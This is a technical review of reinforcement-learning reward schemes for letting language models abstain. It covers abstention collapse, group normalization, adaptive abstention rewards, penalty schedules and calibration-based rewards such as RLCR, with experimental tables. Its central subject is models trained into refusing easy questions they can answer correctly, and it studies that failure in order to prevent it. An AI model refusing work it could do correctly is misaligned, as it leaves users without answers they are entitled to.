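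The three conditions are necessary for a collapse, but they do not guarantee a lasting one. Che and colleagues simulated a model that is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 20% of the other half, or 55% on average. Answering everything loses points once the penalty λ exceeds 1.2, but at penalties up to 3.5 the model was answering some questions within ten units of training time. At λ = 4, reaching that point took between 7,400 and more than 10 million units, depending on how well the model's internal signal separated the two kinds of question. At λ = 4.5, the model was still answering nothing after 10,000 units, although the best policy would have answered up to 47% of the questions.

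### Ten steps to refusal

Che and colleagues then produced a collapse in an actual language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They mixed short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA so that answering everything would lose points. The model was right 15–35% of the time on 80% of the training questions and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The threshold was 82%, as in the table above.

Each reply had to begin with one of two tokens, one committing the model to answer and the other to refuse. The exact probability of answering could therefore be read from the model's output instead of estimated from samples. The training algorithm compared each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question and did not divide the difference by the standard deviation.

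Across 500 easy questions that the model had not trained on, its median probability of answering was 1.000 before training. In all three runs, the median fell to 0.008 or less within ten steps and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

Che and colleagues found that the model could still answer the same questions when forced to, and it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training. They sampled 256 forced answers to each question at several points in training. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, these samples showed with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy was above the threshold at every one of those points. Answering those questions would therefore have earned the model more reward on average than refusing them.

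A control run used the same questions and random numbers and kept the KL penalty on the hard questions, but ignored their rewards. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement in all three repetitions. So the losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

These forces had also faded by the end of the collapsed runs. The reward's gradient (the combined push on all the model's parameters) was exactly zero on a fixed set of test questions, and the KL penalty's gradient on the decision to answer was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward's gradient had a size of 108 at the same step.

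A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed and then recovered. Even before training, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer when it also had the option to abstain. Its median probability of answering easy questions fell to almost zero by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the median rose to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still refused many easy questions. The theory predicts this kind of late escape, though this was a single run. Many of the runs that other researchers report last only a few hundred steps, and anyone who stopped this run that early would have seen only refusals.

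The experiment shows convincingly that losses on hard questions can make a model refuse easy ones. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Che and colleagues built the question mix to meet their conditions, and they forced the model to decide whether to answer on its first token. They did not test refusals that come after a reasoning model has worked on a problem, sometimes for thousands of tokens.

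### A limit set by average accuracy

Bottman and Oblomkov arrive at the same danger line by a shorter route. Take a group of n replies to one question, k of which are answers and the rest abstentions. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of an answer is

((n − k)/n) × ((1 + λ)p − λ)

and the expected advantage of an abstention has the opposite sign. The number of answers affects only the size of the push. Every mixed group therefore favours answering, on average, if

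λ < p/(1 − p)

This is Chow's rule rearranged, except that Bottman and Oblomkov take p to be the model's average accuracy over the whole training set, measured before training. A model should keep answering below this limit and risks collapse above it. Answering everything also starts to lose points at this limit, as in Che and colleagues' account. The limit is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

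They tested the limit on abstention in 100-step runs on GSM8K. The model's starting accuracy of 70.1% puts the limit at λ = 2.34. Before training, the model declined to answer 2% of the 500 test problems.

| λ | Multiple of the limit | Answering threshold | Runs | Share of problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
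| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% |

At λ = 9.4, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The switch from answering to refusing therefore lies somewhere between 2.9 and 9.4, a range too wide to show whether it is slightly or far above the predicted 2.34. As predicted, no run below 2.34 collapsed.

The results of Mohamadi and colleagues are a further test of the limit, and they fit it well on logic puzzles but badly on medical questions. On the puzzles, the λ = 0 model solved about 84%, which puts the limit at about 5. The models trained at λ = 1, 2 and 5 kept answering, while those trained at λ = 10 and 20 ran into trouble. On MedMCQA, the λ = 0 model got half of the questions right, which puts the limit at about 1, but the models trained at λ = 2 and 5 became selective instead of collapsing.

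So p/(1 − p) is a safe upper bound for the penalty, but exceeding it doesn't always lead to collapse, because p is an average accuracy and doesn't measure how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that quickly learns to tell them apart can stop answering the hard questions before it stops answering the easy ones.

### Improving before giving up

The GSM8K run at λ = 2.9 started above the limit but still ended up answering 94% of the problems. At that penalty, answering earns a higher average reward than refusing once the model is right at least 75% of the time. The model's accuracy when answering passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on the updates favoured answering.

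Part of such a rise in accuracy could come from the model declining its hardest problems, without getting better at any of them. The model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the rest. But at λ = 0.59, where it hardly ever abstained, its accuracy also rose to 79%, so most of the gain probably came from getting better at the problems.

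At λ = 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other, below the 90% needed to make answering worthwhile. Answers disappeared from the training samples somewhere between steps 40 and 80, so the model could no longer improve. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race. Above the limit, each update makes answers rarer, while the remaining answers make the model more accurate. The model recovers if its accuracy passes the threshold while it still answers often enough.

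The most thorough of these tests used Datalog, a logic task in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model could claim without proof that the conclusion followed, which always earned a fixed reward, even when the claim was false. Or it could try to prove that the conclusion did not follow, which earned a larger reward, but only if a checker accepted the proof. The unproved claim was the safe option, just as "I don't know" is when abstaining is rewarded.

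In four runs, attempting a demonstration was initially worth 95% as much on average as the safe option. The share of problems on which the model attempted one fell to between 6% and 48% in these runs, then rose to between 68% and 85% by step 160. The success rate of attempts went from 77% to about 87%. In four matching control runs, which rewarded attempts at random, the model stopped attempting almost completely. When an attempt was initially worth 93% as much as the safe option, one of two runs with the checker recovered in time, and at 80% none did.

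Close to the limit, the outcome depends partly on chance. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simple model of the race and recorded its forecast for a harder version of the task before running the experiment. The forecast was that each of three runs had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None recovered, but at the end of these runs the language model was still attempting 20–47% of the problems, compared with at most 0.2% when the rewards were random.

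The race could also explain the two puzzle models of Mohamadi and colleagues. Answering becomes worthwhile at 91% accuracy when λ = 10 but only at 95% when λ = 20, and the heavier penalty also reduces the answer rate faster. At its most cautious, the λ = 10 model still answered 3% of the easy puzzles. At that rate, about 22% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one answer, which is enough to learn from. At the 0.002% answer rate that Che and colleagues measured, only about one group in 6,000 would.

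Bottman and Oblomkov did not run their random-reward control on these puzzles, so this remains a conjecture. The λ = 10 model might also have recovered because it learned to recognize easy puzzles, without getting better at solving them. The comparison is a reason for some caution about the GSM8K collapses, since those runs stopped at step 100. If Mohamadi and colleagues had stopped the λ = 10 puzzle run at step 80, it would have looked like a near-total collapse on easy puzzles.

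### Raising the penalty later

If a model can survive a harsh penalty only once it is accurate enough, a trainer can begin with payoffs that favour answering and make them harsher afterwards. Bottman and Oblomkov propose this schedule:

1. Train with payoffs at which attempting an answer has the higher average reward for the starting model.
2. Measure the model's success rate again as it improves.
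3. Switch to the intended payoffs once attempting would still have the higher average reward at the new success rate.

For an abstention reward, this means starting with a penalty below p/(1 − p) and raising it as p rises. The GSM8K model could start at λ = 0.59. If its accuracy rose to 79%, the limit would rise from 2.34 to 3.8, and the trainer could raise the penalty to about 3.5. A penalty of 9.4 would still be too high until the model was right more than 90% of the time.

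That example is only a calculation, because Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on Datalog. In one run, they trained the model for 100 steps with attempts worth three times the safe payoff on average, then cut the payoff for a successful attempt to the level that had caused the deep dips described above. The model kept attempting at least 89% of the problems.

On the harder version of the task, three runs that started from the same previously improved model never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. Without the earlier training, runs with the same payoffs fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The first phase on this version gave no credit for an unproved claim, so it was more extreme than a generous payoff for attempts.

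The model's improvement during the first phase seems to matter more than its habit of attempting problems. When Bottman and Oblomkov ran the generous phase with random rewards, the success rate stayed at about 76%. After the cut, the share of problems attempted fell to 29%, then recovered to 83%.

With abstention, a generous first phase carries the opposite risk that the model stops abstaining, so a later penalty has no abstentions to reinforce. *KARL* reports this problem and also finds that a fixed three-outcome reward can lock in too much abstaining early on. In the GSM8K runs at λ = 0.59, the model declined 1–3% of the test problems, so it would still have had some abstentions to learn from. On Datalog, unproved claims had vanished from the samples by the time the payoff was cut. They returned to about 8% of replies within 40 steps, then became rarer again because attempts now had the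 higher average reward.

### When normalization erases the penalty

The collapses described above happened without group normalization. With normalization, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the update from any group that has only two distinct rewards. When answers are rare, it therefore has no effect on the update.

Take a group of eight replies with one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The rewards are −λ once and 0 seven times.

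- The mean is −λ/8.
- The wrong answer lies 7λ/8 below the mean, and each abstention lies λ/8 above it.
- The variance is ((7λ/8)² + 7 × (λ/8)²)/8 = 7λ²/64, so the standard deviation is √7 × λ/8.
- The advantage of the wrong answer is −(7λ/8) divided by (√7 × λ/8), which is −√7, or about −2.65.

The penalty λ cancels, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 100. Without the division, its advantage would be −0.875 at λ = 1 and −8.75 at λ = 10. If the single answer is correct instead, the same steps give it an advantage of +2.65.

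When a group hardly ever contains two answers, the model learns almost entirely from groups with exactly one. For a question that the model gets right with probability p, the average push towards answering is then proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one-half. Even if the trainer set λ = 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, the updates follow a threshold of 50%, as if λ were 1. A penalty below 1 also acts like a penalty of 1, which makes the model more cautious than intended.

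This can keep a model from collapsing, but it also leads to wrong answers. Suppose p is 70% and λ is 4.5, so that each answer loses 0.65 points on average. Once the model has almost stopped answering, normalized updates push it to start again. Working through every possible group of eight replies shows that the push continues until the model answers the question in about 70% of its replies, even though it should never answer. Che and colleagues show that this balance point falls roughly in proportion to the group size as groups get larger, so on questions between the two thresholds, the number of replies per group largely determines how often the model abstains.

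For the mix of 80% hard and 20% easy questions, normalization would weaken the pressure to refuse but not remove it. With p at 25% for hard questions and 95% for easy ones, once answers became rare, the hard questions would push the shared tendency to answer down about 2.2 times as strongly as the easy ones pushed it up. Without normalization, the ratio was 17.

Che and colleagues confirmed the cancellation by training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen language model, with groups of 64 and 256 replies and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When the answer rate was low enough, the size of the penalty did not affect the update. Making the groups four times larger lowered the answer rate at which this began by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4. Their full-model runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so those runs do not show whether a complete GRPO run ends with a threshold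 of 50%.

Filtering out uninformative groups doesn't prevent a collapse. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards any group whose replies all earn the same reward and samples new groups. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's expected effect per sampled reply. If the model answered only 0.1% of the time, the trainer would have to sample about 125 groups of eight replies to find one that contained an answer.

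### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Wei and colleagues used the payoffs 1, 0 and −1 in *TruthRL*, and their models still answered many questions. Che and colleagues offer three reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory. First, at λ = 1 the threshold is already 50%, so normalization has nothing to distort. Second, the training questions may have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents to consult, that answering gained points on average. Third, if answering did lose points, a rising reward could be a sign that the models were slowly moving toward refusal.

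The point about normalization is sound, but training can collapse without normalization, as it did in the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs.

The results for the models with retrieval fit the suggestion that answering gained points. On CRAG, which also supplied the training questions, the untrained Llama had a truthfulness score of about 5, meaning it gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. At λ = 1, answering therefore gained slightly more points than it lost on average, so one of the conditions for collapse was missing.

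The results without retrieval are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Before training, Llama was right on fewer than half of the questions it answered, so answering lost points on average. Yet training didn't lead it to refuse every question, and it gave nearly as many correct answers as before. Qwen became much more cautious, but it still answered about 32% of the questions and got 59% of those right. These figures are averages over four benchmarks, while the training questions came only from CRAG, so the average loss during training may have been smaller than they suggest.

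A gradual increase in refusals can't explain these results, because a model on that plateau would answer almost nothing. The models don't seem to have avoided that outcome by becoming more accurate, since Llama's share of correct answers fell slightly. The most likely explanation is that both models learned to separate good answers from bad ones before their general tendency to answer dropped very far.

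The mild penalty probably gave them time to do so. A model that is right 40% of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per answer at λ = 1 but 2.3 points at λ = 4.5. Without group normalization, the higher penalty would therefore push the model towards refusal more than ten times as hard on the same questions.

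## Abstention rewards that follow the model's measured success rate

With fixed payoffs, a model stops answering unless it first gets better or learns to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Several methods try to ease this problem by setting the abstention reward for each question according to how often the model gets that question right. Under GRPO, estimating this rate takes almost no extra computation, because the trainer has already sampled and graded a group of replies to each question.

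The most common rule rewards abstaining only when no reply in the group is correct. *KARL*, *REIN* and *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) all use it. Other researchers use the same rule to assign knowledge labels, but these papers apply it to fresh replies.

### Fresh estimates and stored labels

Unlike a knowledge label, a fresh estimate comes from the current model, so it can reflect answers learned during training. Each estimate is up to date when the trainer uses it, but *KARL* makes only one pass through its 19,200 training questions, so it never revises the estimates.

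A success rate measured from eight answers is also noisier than a label based on 256 samples. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers will contain no correct one, and the update will then reward abstaining. The label would almost certainly mark the same question as known.

The rule has a cut-off too, although the trainer never states it. In *KARL*, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and an abstention earns 1 if no reply in the group is correct and −1 otherwise. Suppose seven of eight replies attempt an answer and one abstains. The abstention earns 1 with probability (1 − p)⁷, and each answer earns 1 with probability p. These are equal when p is about 20%, so abstaining is the better choice only below that. (Group normalization moves the figure to about 22%.)

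If seven replies abstain and one answers, the abstentions earn 1 exactly when the answer is wrong, so answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the answer has a 50% chance of being correct. A model that abstains more often must therefore be more accurate before answering is worthwhile, which is an unintended effect.

The cut-off also depends on group size. With one abstention per group, it is about 32% for groups of four and 13% for groups of 16. *KARL* tested groups of four, eight and 16 on NaturalQuestions. Llama's abstention rate fell from 57% with groups of four to 41% with groups of eight, as the lower cut-off suggests, but it was still 42% with groups of 16.

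*REIN* checked its trained model's abstentions against 64 new samples per question. Depending on the test set, 78–83% of the abstentions were on questions where none of the 64 samples was correct. The model abstained on 66–73% of all such questions. This is a reasonable match, but the check uses the same none-correct rule as the training, so it can't show whether the rule is a good one.

*REIN* trained its models on GSM8K. On that dataset, adding the abstention reward to a reward for accuracy and format cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from about 15% to 9% of all problems, while correct answers fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%.

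### KARL's two stages

*KARL* is motivated by a failure of the fixed payoffs 1, 0 and −1. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with them on NaturalQuestions in batches of 64 questions, it quickly began abstaining on everything. With batches of 128 and 256, the collapse was less severe, but the model's share of correct answers fell early in training.

The paper attributes what it calls an "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups always favour abstaining, and early in training they are the most common kind of group that affects abstention.

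The boundary-aware reward doesn't weaken this push, because normalization gives an abstention in such a group the same advantage whether it earns 0 or 1. Used alone, the boundary-aware reward did about as well as the fixed one.

Most of the improvement came from splitting the training into two stages:

1. For the first half of training, half of the questions use a reward for accuracy alone, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups without a correct answer then have no effect. The other half use the boundary-aware reward, so that abstentions don't disappear.
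2. For the second half, every question uses the boundary-aware reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

The table shows how the length of the first stage changes Llama's results on NaturalQuestions.

| Share of training in the first stage | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 22.0 |
| 25% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 18.5% | 22.1 |
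| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| 75% | 43.9% | 32.1% | 24.0% | 19.9 |
| 100% | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | 19.2 |

A longer first stage usually produces more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. The timing of the switch therefore affects how cautious the model is, much as a penalty would, but it has no simple relation to how harmful an error is.

A model trained with the full two-stage method also answers more questions than one trained with the fixed payoffs of *TruthRL*. The last column of the table below gives the penalty λ at which the two models would score equally. The two-stage model scores higher only when λ is below that value.

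| Model and test set | Two-stage: correct | Two-stage: wrong | Fixed: correct | Fixed: wrong | Equal at λ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 42.7% | 16.7% | 34.9% | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 67.9% | 8.6% | 61.4% | 6.3% | 2.8 |
| Llama, BioASQ (biomedicine) | 57.7% | 9.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 3.4 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.0% | 10.9% | 71.9% | 10.0% | 9.0 |
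| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 26.3% | 24.2% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 51.7% | 17.4% | 39.2% | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.0% | 21.8% | 25.2% | 7.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 87.2% | 10.5% | 83.6% | 8.2% | 1.6 |

When a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains (λ = 1, the penalty built into the fixed reward), the two-stage model scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons, so it does more than answer more questions with less caution. But when a wrong answer loses twice as much, the model trained with the fixed reward scores higher in five of the eight.

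*KARL* uses a reliability score that simplifies to T + U(1 − U), where T is the share of correct answers and U the share of abstentions. The paper claims the highest score in all eight comparisons, but its results show the fixed reward scoring higher in one of them, Qwen on ARC-Challenge (91.1 against 89.4). Turning a wrong answer into an abstention raises the score while the model abstains on less than half of the questions, and lowers it beyond that. The fixed-reward Qwen model abstains on 83% of NaturalQuestions, so it scores 26 against the two-stage model's 51, although it does better on correct answers minus wrong ones (6.8 against 2.1).

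The method also depends on the difficulty of the training questions. When Llama trained on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a correct reply, and the trained model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong. Training on questions it got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as the usual mix.

### TIAR's reward leaves the threshold at 50%

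*TIAR* uses the share of correct answers instead of checking only for a single success. If a group contains n_c correct and n_w wrong replies, the estimate is

p̂ = n_c / (n_c + n_w)

With payoffs of 1 and −1, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. *TIAR* subtracts the gain from the loss and takes the result as the proper reward for abstaining:

(1 − p̂) − p̂ = 1 − 2p̂

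The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The paper argues that this removes the fixed threshold of the ordinary three-outcome reward. It doesn't. The expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is better when

1 − 2p > 2p − 1

which means p < 0.5, exactly as before. The difference between the two has doubled, from 2p − 1 to 4p − 2. At p = 20%, for example, abstaining used to be better by 0.6 points and is now better by 1.2.

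The derivation counts the benefit of abstaining twice. When abstaining earns 0, it already beats answering by 1 − 2p on average, and the new reward adds the same amount again. The same double counting occurs with other penalties. If a wrong answer loses λ, the corresponding reward for abstaining would be λ − (1 + λ)p, and the threshold would stay at λ/(1 + λ).

Putting the new reward directly into GRPO would also change the group's average, which would shrink the advantage of the few correct answers on hard questions. *TIAR* therefore calculates the advantages from the usual payoffs and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions. In a group with two correct, four wrong and two abstaining replies, p̂ is one-third, and the advantage of an abstention rises from 0.30 to 0.63. With five correct, one wrong and two abstaining, it falls from −0.71 to −1.37. The added term always has the same sign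 as the original advantage, so it increases the advantage's magnitude.

This could still help a model learn faster. The formula is linear in p̂, so errors in small samples average out over many groups, which isn't true of the any-correct rule.

The measured gains are too small to show whether a reward that follows the model's success rate works better than a fixed one. *TIAR* trained each model once, for 20 steps on 656 questions. On Llama, its reward gave a higher abstention F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and 31 coin tosses would give at least 17 heads about 36% of the time. Across the six datasets with detailed results, the average F1 rose from 77.8 to 78.2 for Llama and fell from 86.0 to 85.3 for Qwen3-8B.

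The abstract's claim of the best F1 in five of six categories is true only if one takes the better of the two models in each category and counts ties as best.

A test of smaller additions also suggests that the 0.4-point gain is noise. Adding only 0.3 times the adjustment lowered Llama's average F1 on the six datasets by 1.5 points, to 76.3, while adding half gave 78.2. There is no obvious reason why a small addition should do worse than both none and a larger one, and if chance caused that drop, it could easily have caused the smaller gain.

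### Agents that search for evidence

A search agent is a model that sends queries to a search tool, reads the results and repeats this until it answers or gives up. It can fail because it reasons badly or because the search finds nothing useful. One agent was asked for the total highway length in the city where a Chinese emperor received a certain visitor. It identified the city as Nanjing, but the documents gave only the city's highway density, so it replied that it didn't have enough information.

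Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, describe that case. (The lead author is not the Zhang behind R-Tuning.) Their method, AWA-RL, trains agents to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it hasn't faced the live web. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and the reward for abstaining starts from

1 − p^γ

where p is the agent's success rate on that question and γ, the "courage factor", lies between 0 and 1. Lower values of γ make abstaining less rewarding.

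The success rate p covers searching and reasoning together. Zhang and colleagues measure it once, before this training, on a version of the agent that never abstains, so it isn't updated as the model changes during training. This makes p a knowledge label with a numerical value instead of "known" or "unknown".

The trainer also corrects the abstention reward according to how often the current agent abstains. The target abstention rate is the average of 1 − p^γ over a batch of questions, and it isn't updated as the agent improves. If the agent abstains more often than the target, the reward for abstaining falls, towards −1 if it abstains on everything. If it abstains less often, the reward rises towards 1. For example, if the target is 20% and the agent abstains on 36% of the questions, a reward of 0.3 falls to 0.04. The trainer smooths this correction over time so that one unusual batch doesn't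 change it much.

If p still matches the agent's success rate and the correction is zero, answering is worthwhile when p > 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 50% at γ = 1, 38% at γ = 0.5 and about 25% at γ = 0.2. A correct answer still earns 1, so the expected reward for answering is p, not p^γ as Zhang and colleagues describe it.

The table compares the method with several fixed rewards for abstaining, using averages over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model was Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of successful searches.

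| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% | 27.6 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 29.7 |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 25.0 |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 29.9 |

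Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, the adaptive reward at γ = 0.2 produced about as many errors and four more correct answers per hundred questions. This helps a user who wants mild caution. For a user who scores a correct answer as +1 and a wrong answer as −1, the best adaptive and fixed settings are practically tied.

Zhang and colleagues choose γ = 0.2 as the best setting because it gives the highest harmonic mean of two quantities, the agent's accuracy on the questions it answers and the share of all questions it answers correctly. Near that setting, answering a question raises this measure on average if the agent has more than about a 29% chance of getting it right, which is equivalent to a penalty of only about 0.4 for a wrong answer.

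The adaptive reward made a much bigger difference when training began without the search examples. A fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions, although the threshold was only 5%. Normalization probably contributed, since in many groups it makes a reward of 0.05 count as much as one of 0.9. With the adaptive reward at γ = 0.2, the agent got 45.9% right and abstained on 24.6%. The correction for abstaining too often may account for most of the improvement, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it separately from the question-by-question reward.

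Liu and colleagues estimate the success rate from the current agent. They add 0.5 for an abstention if no reply in the group is correct. Early in training, they switch this bonus off unless abstentions fall below 5% of replies. Once the agent's score on a validation set stops rising, they apply the bonus in full, except on questions where the agent's replies vary widely, which they take as a sign that it is still exploring.

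On Qwen2.5-3B, the adaptive reward gave 44.8% correct answers, 16.8% abstentions and about 38% wrong answers. A fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining gave 30.6% correct answers, 53.1% abstentions and about 16% wrong answers. Since the reward is up to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a completely wrong one, a fixed 0.5 for abstaining implies a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 1. At that penalty, the fixed-reward model, which Liu and colleagues call too conservative, scores about 14 points and the adaptive model about 6. The adaptive model scores higher only if λ is below about 0.64.

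The any-correct rule has a weakness when used to train search agents. If only one of eight searches finds the right document, an agent that admits its search failed gets no bonus, so it earns no more than one that invents an answer. In *REIN*, which doesn't involve search, the corresponding part of the reward even gives an abstention −1 and a wrong answer 0. AWA-RL usually avoids this, because its reward for abstaining stays above zero unless the agent is abstaining too often.

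### The loss of a fixed cost of error

With fixed payoffs of 1, 0 and −λ, anyone can calculate when the model should answer, even if training doesn't get the model to follow that rule exactly. An adaptive reward can treat two equally uncertain answers differently. Under AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 and no batch correction, abstaining earns 0.37 on a question with an initial success rate of 10%, but only 0.13 on one that started at 50%. If the model now gets both right 25% of the time, it earns more by abstaining on the first and answering the second, even though an error on either would do the same harm to a user who relies on the answers.

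The gain in correct answers may still be worth this, especially where a fixed reward leads to collapse. But a trainer who only wants a model to answer more could lower the penalty instead. *KARL* compared its method with a fixed reward only at λ = 1. The comparison in AWA-RL covers several fixed rewards, and the advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more cautious.

Another option is to base a single abstention reward for all questions on the model's average success rate. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a method by Arora and colleagues (2026) that keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the current success rate. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and the multiple is 0.8, abstaining earns 0.4 when the model is right half the time and 0.64 when it is right 80% of the time. Because the multiple is below 1, answering everything always earns more on average than refusing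 everything, which removes one of the conditions for collapse. The confidence threshold for answering is the same for every question at any given moment, but it rises as the model improves, even if errors have not become more harmful.

A trainer can keep the intended penalty for errors by using the success rate only to decide when to change the rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov's schedule works this way, whereas *KARL* switches halfway through training regardless of how well the model is doing. *KARL* also didn't test the fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 after its first stage, which would have shown whether the second stage needs an adaptive reward.

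## Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Che and colleagues remedy collapse by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and states how likely its answer is to be right. The reward depends on that stated probability and on whether the answer was right, so the trainer doesn't need knowledge labels or a penalty chosen in advance.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

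Training rewards exaggeration if it deducts the gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 70% loses 0.3 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, or 0.42 on average. If it states 100%, it loses only 0.3 on average.

Squaring the gap solves the problem and gives the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. Lower scores are better.

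| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the model states confidence c and is right with probability p, the average score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states. The second is zero when c equals p and grows as c moves away from p in either direction, so stating the true probability always gives the best average score.

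A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Another proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where higher is better. At p = 70%, a model that states 70% scores −0.61 on average, compared with −0.76 if it states 90% and −1.39 if it states 99%. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer stated at 99% loses 0.98 under the Brier score but 4.6 under the logarithmic score, where the loss grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%.

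Each answer is either right or wrong, so p means the share of right answers among those that look equally reliable to the model. If the model can't tell two kinds of answer apart, the best confidence it can state is their combined success rate.

### Adding credit for a correct answer

The Brier score alone gives a perfect mark to a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore combine it with the usual reward for correctness in a method called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

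reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99 and one stated at 50% earns 0.75. A wrong answer earns −0.25 at 50% and −0.81 at 90%. The average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

A calibrated model, for which c equals p, therefore earns an average reward of p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Since p² increases with p from 0 to 1, the model always earns more on average by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right.

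However, this reward gives a model less incentive to answer hard questions correctly. At the same stated confidence c, a right answer scores 2c more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but 0.2 at 10%, while a reward for correctness alone always gives a difference of 1.

With RLCR, the model can also learn from a group of replies that are all wrong. If four wrong replies state confidences of 90%, 50%, 30% and 10%, they receive rewards of −0.81, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01. The group average is −0.29, so the update makes the first reply less likely and the other three more likely, the last one most of all. With a reward for accuracy alone, such a group has no effect.

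Rewarding accurate confidence also removes the incentive that causes abstention collapse. At a penalty of λ = 4.5, a model that is right 25% of the time loses about 3.1 points per answer on average. Under RLCR, it loses 0.5 points if it states 100% confidence but earns 0.06 if it states 25%. The model can therefore stop losing points by stating lower confidence and keep answering.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

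Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, they removed both of the paragraphs needed to find the answer, and for another third they removed one of the two. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used GRPO without group normalization or a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

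The researchers compared RLCR with a model that was trained only for correctness and asked for its confidence only at test time. They also trained separate classifiers, each a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether that model's answers were right. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions that came with all the text needed to answer them, and averages over six datasets not used in training.

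| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
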